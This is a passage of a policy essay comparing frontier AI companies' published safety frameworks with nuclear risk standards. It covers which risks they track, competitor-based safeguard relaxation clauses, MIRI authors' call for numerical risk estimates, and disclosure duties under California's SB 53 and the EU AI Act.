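Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies track between two and four kinds of risk, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. These are all things that a model might do or help a person do. Most of the companies don't explain why they left other risks out, and hardly any commit to looking for new kinds. Cohere, a Canadian developer, says it excludes nuclear and self-replication risks because the studies of them are still immature. Nuclear rule-makers don't include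 poor understanding among the grounds for dropping a hazard, and it should make an analyst more cautious.

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This resembles another nuclear argument, that a facility would add little to the harm. OpenAI had a similar clause. The reasoning may hold for one company at one moment, but Stelling and colleagues warn that developers can all relax their standards together if each measures itself against the least careful.

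G42, which leads the Stargate UAE project, did best on one point relevant to seizure. Its policy calls for protecting models so well that a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, would be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights. Taken literally, that covers soldiers as well as hackers. But the policy doesn't put a number on "highly unlikely", and after the Gulf strikes it would be useful to know whether G42 means one chance in 100 a year or one in 100,000.

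### The demand for numbers

Collman, Rogero and Brewer want developers to publish such figures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superhuman AI to end in disaster, but speak for themselves, not for the institute. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviews five frameworks from 2023 to 2025, several of which the companies have since replaced.

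Frontier AI developers' safety frameworks list foreseeable dangers and describe a response to each. Collman and colleagues object that this treats everything missing from the list as safe enough to ignore. They think a framework should help a developer estimate the total risk and stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. That estimate requires the chances that the developer has failed to foresee a dangerous ability, that its tests miss one, and that it has no adequate safeguard, plus the risk left over after it has done everything it can.

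Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues argue that a well-supported claim that the risk is below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but that a lack of understanding would not. The same test works for external events. A developer could justify excluding one by showing that its frequency is low or that the damage would be harmless.

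MIRI anticipates the objection that critics would attack any figures the companies gave. It replies that this is largely the purpose of publishing them, since others can then find the mistakes. It accepts that a figure may begin as a guess. The guess can still do harm if managers forget where it came from, and for some of these questions the honest range might run from one in ten to one in a million. Even a range that wide is worth publishing, because it prevents a company from describing the risk as negligible. OpenAI's September remarks about the difficulty of matching nuclear rigour are not a reply to MIRI, but they amount to a partial admission that the evidence for precise figures does not exist yet.

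### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is one of two sets of rules that now require developers to explain their reasoning in writing. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a breach.

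The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, under which they supply a framework to the AI Office. The public may not see the same document. OpenAI describes its published framework as the "publicly available summary" of the one it keeps for the Code. The summary doesn't analyse the loss of a data centre, but the fuller version may, and outsiders can't check.

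The Californian penalty gives companies a reason to avoid specific commitments, because a court can test a promise to keep some risk below 10^-6 a year much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Stelling and colleagues recognise that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and regard that exposure as the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. But a cautious lawyer will probably advise a company to keep its wording loose unless regulators also ask for specific commitments.

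OpenAI also writes a report on the risks and safeguards of each model the framework covers. For models under the EU rules, it updates the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. Its examples of what could weaken that basis are further training, wider use within OpenAI's systems and a serious incident. Every six months, it also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed. The six-month check would therefore not require OpenAI to revise its report if it moved an unchanged model to a data centre near a war.
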